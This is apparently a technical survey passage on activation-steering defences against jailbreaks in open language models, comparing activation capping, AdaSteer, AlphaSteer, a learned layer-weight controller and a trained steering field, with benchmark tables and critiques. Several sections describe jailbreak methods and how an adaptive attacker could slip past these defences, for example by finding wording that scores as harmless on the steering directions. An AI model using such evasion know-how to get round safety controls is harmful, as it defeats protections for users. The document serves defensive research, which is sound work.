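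### Activation capping

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested the smallest sufficient push against jailbreaks along a direction that represents the model's usual character rather than refusal. Three of the five authors work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The team asked open models to play 275 characters, such as a jester or a ghost, and recorded the activations over the responses. They then subtracted the average for the role-playing responses from the average for the model's ordinary responses to get the assistant axis. Activations lie high on this axis when the model behaves as a normal AI assistant and lower when it takes on another character.

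Activation capping keeps the position from falling below a minimum:

α = max(0, τ − v · h)

This is the earlier formula with w = v. It brings the activation exactly to τ only if the axis v has length 1, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it. If v had length 2, the same α would move the position four times as far as intended. The calculation runs again at every token, so capping can take effect if a model shifts into another character partway through a conversation.

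Lu and colleagues chose τ by measuring positions in 912,000 responses, including ordinary ones and role-play, and trying four percentiles of the distribution. The 25th gave the best trade-off. They report that this percentile lies close to the average position of an ordinary response, so some ordinary responses probably start below the cap and receive a small push. Capping only one layer had little useful effect. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the later half of each model.

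The jailbreaks told the model to play a character likely to help with a harmful request, such as an extremist who promotes violence. They produced harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time in the paper's three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests on their own. On Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

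The 60% is a relative reduction, so harmful response rates of 65% to 89% would fall to about 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues used the same jailbreak and capability tests to choose the layers and the cap, so the results may be somewhat worse on new prompts. They also checked the chosen setting on several longer conversations. In one, Qwen played an information broker who helps with insider trading. It gave out unethical information without capping, but with capping it kept the role and refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

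None of the four capability tests measures over-refusal or focuses on harmless role-play. The axis measures distance from the usual assistant, which correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful responses across the 275 characters (between 0.39 and 0.52 in absolute value). For example, an angel and a demon lie at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon produced more harmful responses. A cap would push both back by a similar amount, so it may spoil some harmless fiction while stopping a harmful character.

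### AdaSteer's two directions

AdaSteer, which Zhao and colleagues published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025, directly addresses the problem of harmless prompts. It measures how close a prompt is to refusal and, separately, how harmful the prompt appears, then uses both measurements to set the strength of a push towards refusal and a push towards compliance.

The refusal direction is the one described in the first section, which contrasts harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. The harmfulness direction is also a difference of means, taken at the last token of the prompt:

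harmfulness direction = (mean h for harmless prompts that it answered) − (mean h for harmful prompts that it answered)

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, so the main difference between the two groups should be refusal. The harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmful and less harmful prompts that the model answered, so the main difference there should be harm. Despite its name, the harmfulness direction points toward less harmful prompts.

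Both comparisons include the harmful prompts that the model answered, and AdaSteer uses their mean as the origin for both measurements:

p = (h − mean h for harmful prompts that the model answered) · direction

These prompts are scarce because a safety-trained model refuses most plain harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues used 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 5 for Gemma-2-9B, along with the same number each of refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. Gemma's two directions therefore come from only five prompts of each kind, compared with the usual 128. Averages of five activations can easily reflect quirks of the examples, so the measured positions need checking on new prompts.

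### Fitting the two lines

Zhao and colleagues steered the model on harmful prompts it had answered and recorded the α that made it refuse. Prompts further from refusal needed a larger α, and the relationship was almost linear. The smallest-push formula also predicts a linear relationship, since α is proportional to the distance from the target. But AdaSteer steers every layer, and the pushes at earlier layers affect later ones, so measuring the slope is safer than deriving it from one layer.

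For the push towards compliance, they used harmless prompts from OR-Bench that the model wrongly refused, and recorded the steering strength at which it began to answer. Each direction therefore has its own line, α = w × p + b. A prompt's position along the refusal direction, p_r, sets the refusal strength, α_r, and its position along the harmfulness direction, p_c, sets the compliance strength, α_c.

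Their paper calls the fitting logistic regression, although both formulas are straight lines. Each strength also has an upper and a lower cut-off, because extreme values can make the text fall apart. AdaSteer calculates both strengths from the prompt and then steers with:

h ← h + α_r v_r + α_c v_c

Zhao and colleagues adjusted the lines with a grid search on additional OR-Bench prompts and four of the five most popular templates from a jailbreak website. They kept the fifth template, AIM, for testing. AIM tells the model to play an amoral character, so it probably resembles the tuning templates more than the other six test attacks do.

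Each model needs its own ten numbers: two layers at which to measure the positions, two slopes, two intercepts and four cut-offs. For instance, the slope of the compliance line is 0.017 for Llama and −0.06 for Qwen. A formula therefore takes more tuning than a fixed α, though the developer tunes it only once for each model.

The cut-offs also make the refusal strength change less gradually than it would under the formula alone. For Llama, the formula is α_r = −0.02 × p_r − 1.2, with a minimum of 0.08 and a maximum of 0.22. A prompt at −68 gets 0.16, but every prompt above −64 gets the minimum and every prompt below −71 gets the maximum. AdaSteer therefore gives Llama one of two refusal strengths at most positions.

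### Why refusal alone is a poor guide

The next table gives average positions and strengths for some of the Llama tests, counting only prompts that the model answered without steering. AutoDAN, like GCG, searches automatically for jailbreak wording, and ReNeLLM disguises a request as a task such as editing code.

| | Position along refusal | Refusal strength | Position along harmfulness | Compliance strength |
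|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN attacks | −74.84 | 0.22 | −17.36 | 0.03 |
| ReNeLLM attacks | −65.07 | 0.13 | −25.55 | −0.11 |
| GCG attacks | −26.36 | 0.08 | −17.01 | 0.01 |
| XSTest, harmless | −40.65 | 0.08 | 18.36 | 0.32 |
| AlpacaEval, harmless | −50.96 | 0.09 | 5.98 | 0.22 |

AlpacaEval's everyday instructions lie further from refusal than GCG attacks do. If α depended only on this position and rose with distance from refusal, steering GCG attacks strongly enough to stop them would mean steering the average AlpacaEval prompt at least as strongly. In practice, the two receive almost the same refusal strength because both lie in the range where the minimum applies.

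Along the harmfulness direction, AlpacaEval prompts lie on the harmless side of the origin and receive a compliance strength of 0.22, while GCG attacks lie on the harmful side and receive 0.01. The compliance push therefore offsets much of the refusal push on the harmless prompts but little of it on the attacks. For ReNeLLM, the compliance strength is negative, which adds to the push towards refusal.

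The published compliance strength of 0.32 for XSTest is above Llama's stated maximum of 0.25, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. This doesn't affect the main contrast, since XSTest and AlpacaEval both receive far more compliance steering than the attacks.

AdaSteer reads two directions, but by its published formula it pushes along only one. The compliance vector is:

v_c = (refusal direction) × (refusal direction · harmfulness direction)

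The second factor is a single number, so v_c is parallel to the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues reverse the sign of v_c if adding it fails to make the model more compliant. At each layer, the two pushes therefore add up to one stronger or weaker push along the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction mainly helps determine how strong that push should be.

### Results on three models

The tests covered seven jailbreak attacks, each applied to harmful requests from AdvBench. Each cell gives the result first without steering, then with AdaSteer. Compliance is the average across XSTest and OKTest.

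| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence success rate | 44.6 → 91.9 | 41.4 → 91.7 | 30.3 → 85.9 |
| Compliance rate | 94.4 → 97.9 | 95.0 → 91.1 | 86.3 → 92.8 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 50.0 → 50.0 | 50.0 → 48.4 | 50.0 → 48.3 |

The paper reports an average defence rate of 38.14% for Llama without steering, but its figures for the seven attacks average 44.57%. The reported average would be right if Llama had refused 22% of the attacks in other languages instead of the stated 67%. AdaSteer therefore raises Llama's average by either 47 or 54 percentage points, which is a large improvement in both cases.

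AdaSteer improved refusal rates most against attacks that the models rarely or never refused without steering. None of the three models refused cipher attacks without steering, but with AdaSteer they refused 82%, 88% and 75% of them. Qwen's refusal rate against ReNeLLM rose from 3% to 96%. The only decline was in Gemma's refusal rate against GCG, which fell from 90% to 86%.

Llama and Gemma also refused fewer harmless questions than they did without steering. AdaSteer's push towards compliance can correct some of the model's own false refusals, which a defence that only pushes towards refusal normally can't do.

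On Qwen, compliance fell by an average of about 4 points across the two test sets. It fell from 94% to 87% on one and from 96% to 95.2% on the other, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which is which. The larger fall was probably on OKTest, because 87% is exactly 261 of OKTest's 300 questions but not a whole number of XSTest's 250.

The positions of the prompts in Qwen help to explain the fall. Along the refusal direction, OKTest questions average 121.98 and the attacks that include Base64 prompts average 122.00, so both receive a refusal strength of 0.16. The harmfulness direction does little to correct this, because OKTest receives a compliance strength of only 0.12, compared with 0.30 for XSTest. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this direction doesn't clearly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in Qwen, and credit the grid search for the good overall result.

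The defence rate also rose in other sizes of Qwen2.5, from 24% to 80% in the 3-billion-parameter version and from 60% to 94% in the 14-billion one. Neither lost more than 1 point on XSTest or OKTest, so the 7-billion version had the worst over-refusal of the three. The 3-billion version lost the most quality on everyday instructions, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 45.7%. Zhao and colleagues did not test models above 14 billion parameters.

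### Removing one part at a time

Ablations remove or replace one part of a method to show what each push contributes. Each cell gives the defence success rate, the compliance rate and the AlpacaEval win rate, in that order.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdaSteer | 91.9 / 97.8 / 50.0 | 91.7 / 91.1 / 48.4 | 85.9 / 92.8 / 48.3 |
| No compliance push | 91.6 / 74.4 / 45.7 | 92.9 / 79.6 / 36.4 | 92.1 / 90.2 / 33.1 |
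| No refusal push | 39.6 / 98.6 / 50.7 | 46.0 / 96.6 / 48.8 | 56.6 / 88.7 / 50.0 |
| Refusal vector, reversed, as the compliance vector | 92.1 / 95.2 / 47.0 | 87.4 / 90.6 / 48.1 | 91.4 / 96.6 / 46.0 |

Without the compliance push, Llama still stopped nearly as many attacks, but its compliance rate fell from 97.80% to 74.35%. Varying the refusal strength by position was therefore not enough to protect harmless prompts. In Gemma, compliance fell by less than 3 points, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell by 15. Gemma's harmless prompts lie closer to refusal than the attacks do, so the refusal line alone tends to push them less. That may be why compliance fell so little, but it doesn't explain the loss of quality on everyday instructions.

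For the last row, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the special compliance vector matters by replacing it with the refusal vector pointing the other way. They conclude that the replacement is worse because it lowers quality on harmless prompts. The AlpacaEval win rate did fall in all three models, by up to 3 points. But Gemma improved on both jailbreaks and compliance, and the other differences were at most about 4 points. Small differences are to be expected, since the published compliance vector is parallel to the refusal vector.

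Applied alone, the compliance push raised Gemma's defence rate against jailbreaks from 30% to 57%, because the compliance strength is negative for every attack on Gemma and so pushes towards refusal. On Qwen, it lowered the defence rate against AIM from 92% to 25%. AIM prompts average 39.86 along Qwen's harmfulness direction, almost the same as AlpacaEval's 39.93, and receive a compliance strength of 0.31, with no refusal push to counter it.

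The full method restored that rate to 100%, so the refusal push made up for the mistake in this case. But AdaSteer still has a risk that steering only towards refusal doesn't have. If a jailbreak looks harmless along the harmfulness direction, AdaSteer pushes the model to answer it. An attacker who knew how the method worked could search for wording that has this effect.

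## Learning the intervention from data

AdaSteer's formulas use only two directions. Learned steering fits the intervention to examples of harmful and harmless prompts, so the training data largely determines which prompts trigger steering and how strong it is.

### Directions that harmless prompts don't use

AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, steers with the trained matrix Δ introduced in the first section:

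h ← h + αΔh

They build Δ in two stages, first protecting harmless prompts and then fitting the push towards the refusal vector, r, for harmful ones.

The first stage uses the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions x perpendicular to all of them (x · h = 0 for every harmless activation h). A matrix whose rows all lie in this null space therefore maps every harmless activation to zero.

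To find the null space, Sheng and colleagues make the harmless activations the columns of a matrix H and calculate HHᵀ, which is H multiplied by its own transpose. In Llama-3.1-8B, this product has 4,096 rows and columns, however many prompts go into it. They then calculate its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The amount of stretching, called the eigenvalue, shows how far the harmless activations extend along an eigenvector u of length 1:

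eigenvalue of u = sum of (u · h)² over all harmless prompts

An eigenvalue of zero means that no harmless activation extends along u at all. With thousands of varied prompts, exact zeros are unlikely, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. In Llama, this puts about 2,458 directions in the approximate null space and leaves about 1,638 for harmless prompts. The projection matrix P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the approximate null space and removes the rest:

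P = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + … (one term for each eigenvector in the approximate null space)

The harmless prompts were 10,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, 4,000 prompts from a dataset about when models should decline requests, and 900 mathematics problems.

### Fitting the push for harmful prompts

In the second stage, Sheng and colleagues set Δ = MP and choose the matrix M that minimises:

(sum of ‖MPh − r‖² over harmful prompts) + (ridge weight) × ‖MP‖²

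The first part is small when harmful activations receive a push close to r. The second is small when the entries of MP are small, and smaller entries make the fit less sensitive to quirks of the examples. The ridge weight balances the two parts, and Sheng and colleagues generally set it to 10.

They used 2,000 harmful prompts, half of them from JailbreakV-28K, a large collection of jailbreaks. They excluded the attack types they later used for testing. The minimum has an exact formula, so fitting took only 90 seconds on Llama, compared with 20 minutes to fine-tune the model to refuse the same harmful prompts. The fine-tuned model refused only 69% of the test jailbreaks, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 31.4%.

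Because every harmful prompt has the same target, r, the solution has a simple form. Each column of Δ is a multiple of r, so Δh reduces to:

Δh = (w · h) r

Here w is a vector of learned weights. AlphaSteer therefore always pushes along the refusal vector, with a strength of α × (w · h). AlphaSteer is similar to the position-based methods, which also calculate strength from a score. The main difference is that AlphaSteer learns w from thousands of prompts and requires harmless activations to score close to zero.

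This form is also relevant to a warning from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues that AlphaSteer is prone to overfitting when data is scarce, because the number of entries in Δ grows with the square of the activation's dimension. Llama's Δ has about 17 million entries per layer, but w can vary only within the approximate null space, so the fit determines about 2,458 numbers. That is still more than the number of harmful prompts, so the warning is partly justified.

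### An example in two dimensions

Suppose two harmless prompts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), and a harmful prompt has activation (2, 1). The harmless activations lie on the first axis, so their null space is the second axis, and P maps (2, 1) to (0, 1). With a ridge weight of zero, the best fit maps (0, 1) exactly to r. The push is therefore the activation's second coordinate times r.

| Prompt | Activation | Push at α = 1 |
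|---|---|---|
| Harmless, similar to the training prompts | (5, 0) | 0 |
| Harmful, from the training set | (2, 1) | r |
| Harmful, new | (2, 0.5) | 0.5r |
| Harmless, of a new kind | (1, 0.8) | 0.8r |
| Any prompt with a negative second coordinate | (2, −0.5) | −0.5r |

The guarantee covers every activation on the first axis, including (5, 0), which lies well beyond the training examples. It doesn't cover (1, 0.8), because no harmless training prompt had an activation with a component along the second axis. The prompt at (1, 0.8) is harmless, but it gets a stronger push toward refusal than the new harmful prompt. In the last row, the formula pushes away from refusal, which would make a harmful prompt with that activation more likely to succeed.

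A positive ridge weight weakens the push. With n harmful training prompts at (2, 1), the push on each is:

n / (n + ridge weight) × r

The push is 0.5r with one such prompt and a ridge weight of 1, and 0.995r with 2,000 prompts and a ridge weight of 10. In a real model, the ridge weight matters more if harmful activations extend only slightly into the null space, because a full push then requires larger weights.

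### How well the training prompts cover new ones

AlphaSteer's protection of harmless prompts therefore depends on whether new ones stay within the directions that the training prompts used. Sheng and colleagues measure this as a share of the activation's squared length:

coverage = ‖part of h in the harmless directions‖² / ‖h‖²

In the example, (5, 0) has a coverage of 1 and (1, 0.8) has a coverage of 1 / 1.64 ≈ 0.61. For harmless test prompts on Llama, coverage was between 0.959 and 0.993 across the layers. Because coverage uses squared lengths, a coverage of 0.959 still leaves about 20% of the activation's length outside the harmless directions. In two dimensions, the activation (2, 0.41) has a coverage of 0.96 and is still steered by 0.41r. A real model has thousands of other directions, so the remainder can lie mostly at right angles to w, in which case it causes little steering.

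To test the method on a kind of harmless prompt it hadn't been trained on, Sheng and colleagues removed all the mathematics from the training data. Average coverage of mathematics problems fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Accuracy barely changed in Llama and Gemma, and the largest drop was in Qwen, from 95% to 91% on GSM8K. The remaining instructions evidently covered most of the directions that mathematics problems use. This is encouraging, but mathematics problems are an easier case than harmless questions about weapons or crime, because they don't resemble harmful requests.

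Using fewer harmless prompts reduced performance on harmless tasks much more. With 3,000, Llama's XSTest compliance fell from 91.2% to 58%, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 48.1% to 38.4%. With 1,000, performance on harmless tasks fell further, while the defence success rate rose to 99.7%. A thousand activations can span at most 1,000 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so the activations of many harmless prompts lie partly outside that span. AlphaSteer steers those prompts too, which makes it act more like the plain refusal vector.

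The share of directions in the approximate null space has a similar effect. These are the percentages for Llama:

| Share of directions | Defence success rate | XSTest compliance | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | 92.8 | 50.9 | 81 |
| 30% | 92 | 92.4 | 49.9 | 80 |
| 60% | 93 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 84 |
| 90% | 98 | 88.4 | 45.3 | 78 |
| 99% | 99 | 78.0 | 34.3 | 33 |

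A larger share gives w more directions for detecting harm but protects fewer harmless directions. The results barely change between 30% and 60%, so a developer doesn't need to find an exact value.

### Results on three models

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer against the same seven attacks as the plain refusal vector. Each cell gives the percentage without steering, then with AlphaSteer. The defence rates are averages of the paper's figures for individual attacks. For Llama, this gives 93%, while the average given in the paper is 91.93%.

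| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence success rate | 49 → 93 | 21 → 97 | 25 → 98 |
| XSTest compliance | 92.4 → 91.2 | 97.2 → 95.6 | 82.0 → 79.2 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 50.0 → 48.1 | 50.0 → 48.1 | 50.0 → 48.5 |
| MATH accuracy | 45 → 46 | 67 → 65 | 44 → 43 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 81 → 84 | 96 → 95 | 79 → 79 |

AlphaSteer blocked nearly as many attacks as the plain vector, and no score on harmless tasks changed by more than 3 points. Each mathematics score is based on 100 problems, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The weakest result was against cipher attacks on Llama, where the refusal rate rose from 0% to 63%.

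Sheng and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the matrix with a more flexible two-layer neural network. Llama's defence rate stayed at 93%, but its compliance on XSTest fell to 63.6%. They suggest that the network overfitted.

AlphaSteer also raised average refusal of harmful prompts from 58% to 98% on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and from 63% to 94% on one with 3 billion. XSTest compliance fell by less than 3 points on each. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the method works on reasoning models or on models with more than 9 billion parameters, the largest size they tested.

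### The overall strength still matters

Sheng and colleagues raised the strength α from 0 to 0.4. Refusals increased for all seven attacks, while performance on harmless tasks stayed about the same. The activations of harmful prompts moved steadily in one direction, and those of harmless prompts hardly moved, because Δh was much shorter for them. Setting α too high therefore does less damage than it would with a fixed vector, but setting it too low can still leave the model open to attack, as a separate test of newer attacks shows. AdvPrompter uses a second language model to write jailbreaks, and FlipAttack scrambles the order of characters or words. The table gives defence success rates in percent.

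| α | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FlipAttack, first version | 0 | 0 | 2 | 49 | 99 |
| FlipAttack, second version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 84 |
| FlipAttack, third version | 0 | 0 | 15 | 88 | 100 |

A developer who tested only AdvPrompter might choose α = 0.3, which gives no protection against these versions of FlipAttack. Scrambled requests may score low on w · h and so need a higher α to be steered as strongly.

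The chosen strengths were 0.5 for Llama, 0.45 for Qwen and 0.14 for Gemma, all below 1, the value at which the push at each layer would match the target of the fit. One likely reason is that AlphaSteer steers several middle layers, so the pushes add up. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested its trained interventions at four strengths from 0.5 to 1.25 and used 1 by default. For plain refusal steering, it chose 0.3 from three values, which worsened its XSTest result by about 10 percentage points. Training can therefore give a sensible starting value for α, but the developer still has to test values around it.

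### A network that sets the strength for each layer

AlphaSteer calculates a separate score at each layer. *Guiding Giants* (Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar, 2025) introduces Weighted Activation Steering, in which one small neural network, called the controller, sets the strength at every layer.

The controller reads the activations at the last token of the prompt from the last third of the model's layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, that means ten layers of 4,096 numbers each. It passes these through a hidden layer of 1,024 units, then outputs an overall scale, s, and a weight between 0 and 1 for each layer. During the reply, the software adds this vector at each layer:

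push = s × (layer weight) × (global multiplier) × d

The direction d is a fixed unit vector. Hegazy and colleagues calculate it from the output matrix, which converts the final residual stream into scores for words, rather than from the activations of prompts. They average the matrix's vectors for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", then subtract the average for phrases such as "Sure" and "Of course". Adding d at the last layer therefore tends to raise the scores of refusal words directly.

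For training, they recorded activations for harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, and for harmless instructions from Alpaca. The loss function is:

½ × (average of (s − 1)² over harmful prompts) + ½ × (average of s² over harmless prompts)

The controller thus learns to output an s near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for harmless ones. If a group of similar prompts were half harmful and half harmless, the best s for them would be 0.5. In effect, s is a soft detector, like the classifier that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use. Unlike their classifier, the controller sets one scale for the whole reply, so it can't respond if the text turns harmful later.

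Hegazy and colleagues tested the method on toxic prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, and on "in the wild" jailbreak prompts, which people have shared or used. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused without and with steering, then the steered model's AlpacaEval win rate.

| | ToxicChat | In-the-wild jailbreaks | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 → 93.0 | 12.2 → 78.9 | 49.8 |
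| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.0 → 91.0 | 12.0 → 78.0 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 → 95.0 | 14.0 → 81.7 | 49.5 |

These gains are large, and the quality of ordinary answers barely changed. But Mistral's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 65.4% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and from 57.1% to 54.2% on MMLU.

The scoring may exaggerate the gains. Hegazy and colleagues counted refusals mainly by looking for the refusal phrases they had used to build d, with GPT-4o as a second judge. Steering along d makes those phrases more likely, whether or not the rest of the reply is a refusal. Their tests on harmless prompts were AlpacaEval, MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, which provide little evidence about the kind of over-refusal XSTest measures.

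### Did the controller learn the layer weights?

The layer weights strongly affect the results. When Hegazy and colleagues fixed every weight at 0.5, Llama's refusal rate fell from 93.0% to 71.8% on ToxicChat and from 78.9% to 58.6% on the jailbreaks.

It is less clear that training produced the useful pattern. The loss depends only on s, so it gives no direct signal about which layers to steer. Hegazy and colleagues argue that the layer weights are learned indirectly, because they share a hidden layer with s. Training does change that hidden layer, but the loss does not update the final connections from it to the layer weights, so those connections roughly keep their random initial values. The average layer weight of 0.509 is also close to 0.5, which the controller would output for an input of zero.

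The pattern may therefore be largely due to chance. Training the controller from several random starting points would show whether the same layers receive high weights each time. Including the model's actual refusals in the loss would be more direct, but would make training slower.

Hegazy and colleagues set the global multiplier by hand. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Global multiplier | ToxicChat prompts refused | Jailbreaks refused | AlpacaEval win rate |
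|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.2 | 28.4 | 49.9 |
| 1 | 68.7 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| 2 | 93.0 | 78.9 | 49.8 |
| 3 | 94.8 | 81.0 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 95.1 | 81.5 | 42.1 |

They chose a multiplier of 2. Above that value, jailbreak refusals level off at about 81%, probably because the controller gives the remaining jailbreaks an s close to zero, so raising the multiplier to 4 changes little. The fall in the AlpacaEval win rate suggests that some ordinary instructions receive a small positive s, which noticeably steers the model when the multiplier is high.

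### Training on simulated jailbreaks

A learned defence may recognise only attacks like those in its training data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Beyond the Support* by training AlphaSteer on Mistral 7B with different sets of attacks. They used a StrongREJECT model to score replies from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more harmful and specific answers. Training on GCG attacks alone reduced the score for GCG from 63 to 9, but reduced the average for five other attacks only from 59 to 32. Training on all six attacks reduced that average to 5.

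Sheng and colleagues also tested attacks that were not in the training data and got much better results. The difference may come from the 1,000 varied jailbreaks in their training set, which probably resemble new attacks more than GCG prompts alone do.

Chen and colleagues simulate the effect of jailbreaks on activations, so they don't need to collect any. They begin with plain harmful requests that the model refuses and look for directions that change its behaviour when added at an early layer. A useful direction causes a large shift in activations at a later layer, and the shift is similar across many prompts. A penalty keeps the directions from resembling one another.

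They search for 512 such directions in each model. On average, 148 of the 512 directions made Llama 3 8B comply with a harmful request when added on their own, compared with 185 in Qwen2.5-7B and 267 in Mistral 7B. The simulation has its own strength, which they set high enough to change the model's behaviour but low enough to keep its output from becoming nonsense.

To defend against these simulated jailbreaks, they train a small network that assigns each activation a height, f(h). Activations that lead to refusal should be high, and all others lower. Steering moves an activation uphill in 20 small steps:

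h ← h + (step size) × (slope of f at h)

The slope is a vector that points in the steepest uphill direction, so the direction and size of the push can both vary with the activation's position. With a step size of 0.05, 20 steps move an activation a distance of 1 if the slope is a constant 1, but only 0.02 if the slope is a constant 0.02.

Training makes the surface defined by the network almost flat around harmless activations and steep around simulated jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues alternate between searching for simulated jailbreaks where the surface is still too flat to correct them and updating the network to make it steeper there. When they left out the search, the defence improved more slowly and levelled off at a worse score.

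### Lower over-refusal than AlphaSteer, but still high

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on six kinds of attack and on harmless OR-Bench questions close to the boundary between safe and harmful. Each cell lists the results without steering, with AlphaSteer and with the trained field, in that order.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT score, average of six attacks | 14.9 / 5.4 / 4.0 | 59.7 / 5.9 / 5.3 | 33.3 / 4.5 / 4.5 |
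| Harmless OR-Bench questions refused, % | 7.4 / 24.4 / 16.6 | 1.7 / 25.6 / 20.7 | 4.6 / 25.5 / 23.3 |
| GSM8K accuracy, % | 78.3 / 76.8 / 77.0 | 43.0 / 42.6 / 42.6 | 89.9 / 85.4 / 85.9 |

The trained field protected the models about as well as AlphaSteer or slightly better, and caused fewer false refusals. But it still made the models refuse between 17% and 23% of the harmless questions, and in Mistral the rate rose twelvefold. This happened even though the training data included 500 questions of the same kind, from OR-Bench.

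AlphaSteer does much worse here than on XSTest, where Sheng and colleagues found that compliance fell by at most 3 points. OR-Bench questions may be harder, and the amount of harmless training data may also have differed. Chen and colleagues trained their own method on 1,000 harmless prompts. If they trained AlphaSteer on the same prompts, its high over-refusal is what we would expect from Sheng and colleagues' experiments with smaller training sets.

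Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*, also found a trade-off between jailbreaks and over-refusal when they tested AlphaSteer on 12 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. AlphaSteer was the best existing method they tested, but their own method, which edits the model's weights, had an F1 score 11.45% higher. The test was hard for AlphaSteer because they selected prompts that each original model had handled wrongly, including harmless ones it had refused. AlphaSteer is meant to leave the model's responses to harmless prompts unchanged, so it isn't designed to correct those refusals.

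For the trained field, the number of steps replaces α. Chen and colleagues tried 2 to 64 steps and chose 20. More steps lowered the StrongREJECT score and increased false refusals in all three models, with little further protection beyond 16 to 32 steps.

The flexible network contributed only part of the improvement. On Mistral, a linear version with one step refused 23.8% of the harmless questions, one with 20 steps refused 22.5%, and the full network refused 20.7%. Across the same three versions, the StrongREJECT score for GCG fell from 8.1 to 7.5 to 7.1. AlphaSteer improved much more than this when Chen and colleagues trained it on more kinds of attack.

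### Attackers who optimise against the defence

An attacker could bypass the learned defences that leave harmless prompts alone by writing a harmful prompt that they also leave alone. AlphaSteer adds nothing if w · h is zero, Hegazy and colleagues' controller adds nothing if s is zero, and the trained field adds nothing where the gradient is zero. Hegazy and colleagues identify this risk in their own method and call for tests of it.

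Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on Llama with the same 200-step GCG attack they used against the plain refusal vector, giving the attacker full access to the steering. The model refused 95.5% of the resulting prompts, compared with 79.5% for the plain vector. The researchers attribute the difference to a more complex geometry that the attacker must overcome. This explanation is doubtful because AlphaSteer pushes every prompt along the same refusal vector and varies only the strength. A longer attack, or one aimed at lowering w · h, might succeed more often.

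Chen and colleagues ran a more targeted test on Mistral 7B. They optimised GCG prompts against the steered model, then also gave the attacker access to the trained network and optimised for both a harmful reply and a flat slope.

| Setting | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 63.34 |
| Steering, attacker doesn't optimise against it | 7.10 |
| Steering, attacker optimises against the steered model | 12.55 |
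| Steering, attacker also looks for flat ground | 15.54 |

The score more than doubled when the attacker knew about the defence, but it was still only about a quarter of the undefended model's. Both attacks used GCG on a single model, so an attacker with other methods might do better. Chen and colleagues also warn that their simulated jailbreaks may not cover the activations that ciphers or Base64 produce, and none of the six attack types they tested uses encoded text.

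## Steering to reduce over-refusal

Safety-trained models refuse some harmless requests even without steering. Llama 2 7B, for instance, declined to explain how to kill the lights in a room. Steering can make such a model more likely to answer, as AdaSteer's compliance push does, but it may also make the model answer harmful requests.

### Separating false refusal from true refusal

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, try to remove only the mistaken refusals. They take the usual refusal direction as a true-refusal vector and build a second difference of means, also from 128 prompts of each kind:

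false-refusal vector = (mean h for harmless prompts that the model refuses) − (mean h for other harmless prompts)

The wrongly refused prompts come from the hardest part of OR-Bench. To steer the model, they ablate a vector, which means removing its direction from every activation at every layer and token. For a vector w of length 1:

h ← h − (h · w)w

This is steering with α = −(h · w), so the activation determines the steering strength. A developer can also make the change once in the model's weights, and the model then runs at its usual speed.

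Ablating the unmodified false-refusal vector doesn't work, because it overlaps with the true-refusal vector. This table gives the percentage of prompts that Llama 2 7B answered.

| | Harmful | OR-Bench, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.3 | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| True-refusal vector ablated | 93.0 | 100 | 93.0 |
| False-refusal vector ablated | 46.1 | 100 | 90.0 |
| False-refusal vector ablated after removing the overlap | 3.1 | 65.6 | 57.6 |

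Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the part of the false-refusal vector w that lies along the true-refusal vector v, scaled to length 1:

w′ = w − λ(w · v)v

With λ = 1, w′ is at right angles to v, so ablating it doesn't change the activation's component along v. They correct every candidate vector this way, then choose the one that best reduces false refusals. The chosen vector may then come from a different layer. In Llama 3 8B, the most effective true-refusal vectors come from layer 13, but the most effective false-refusal vectors come mostly from layer 24 once λ reaches 0.6.

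### Partial removal as a strength setting

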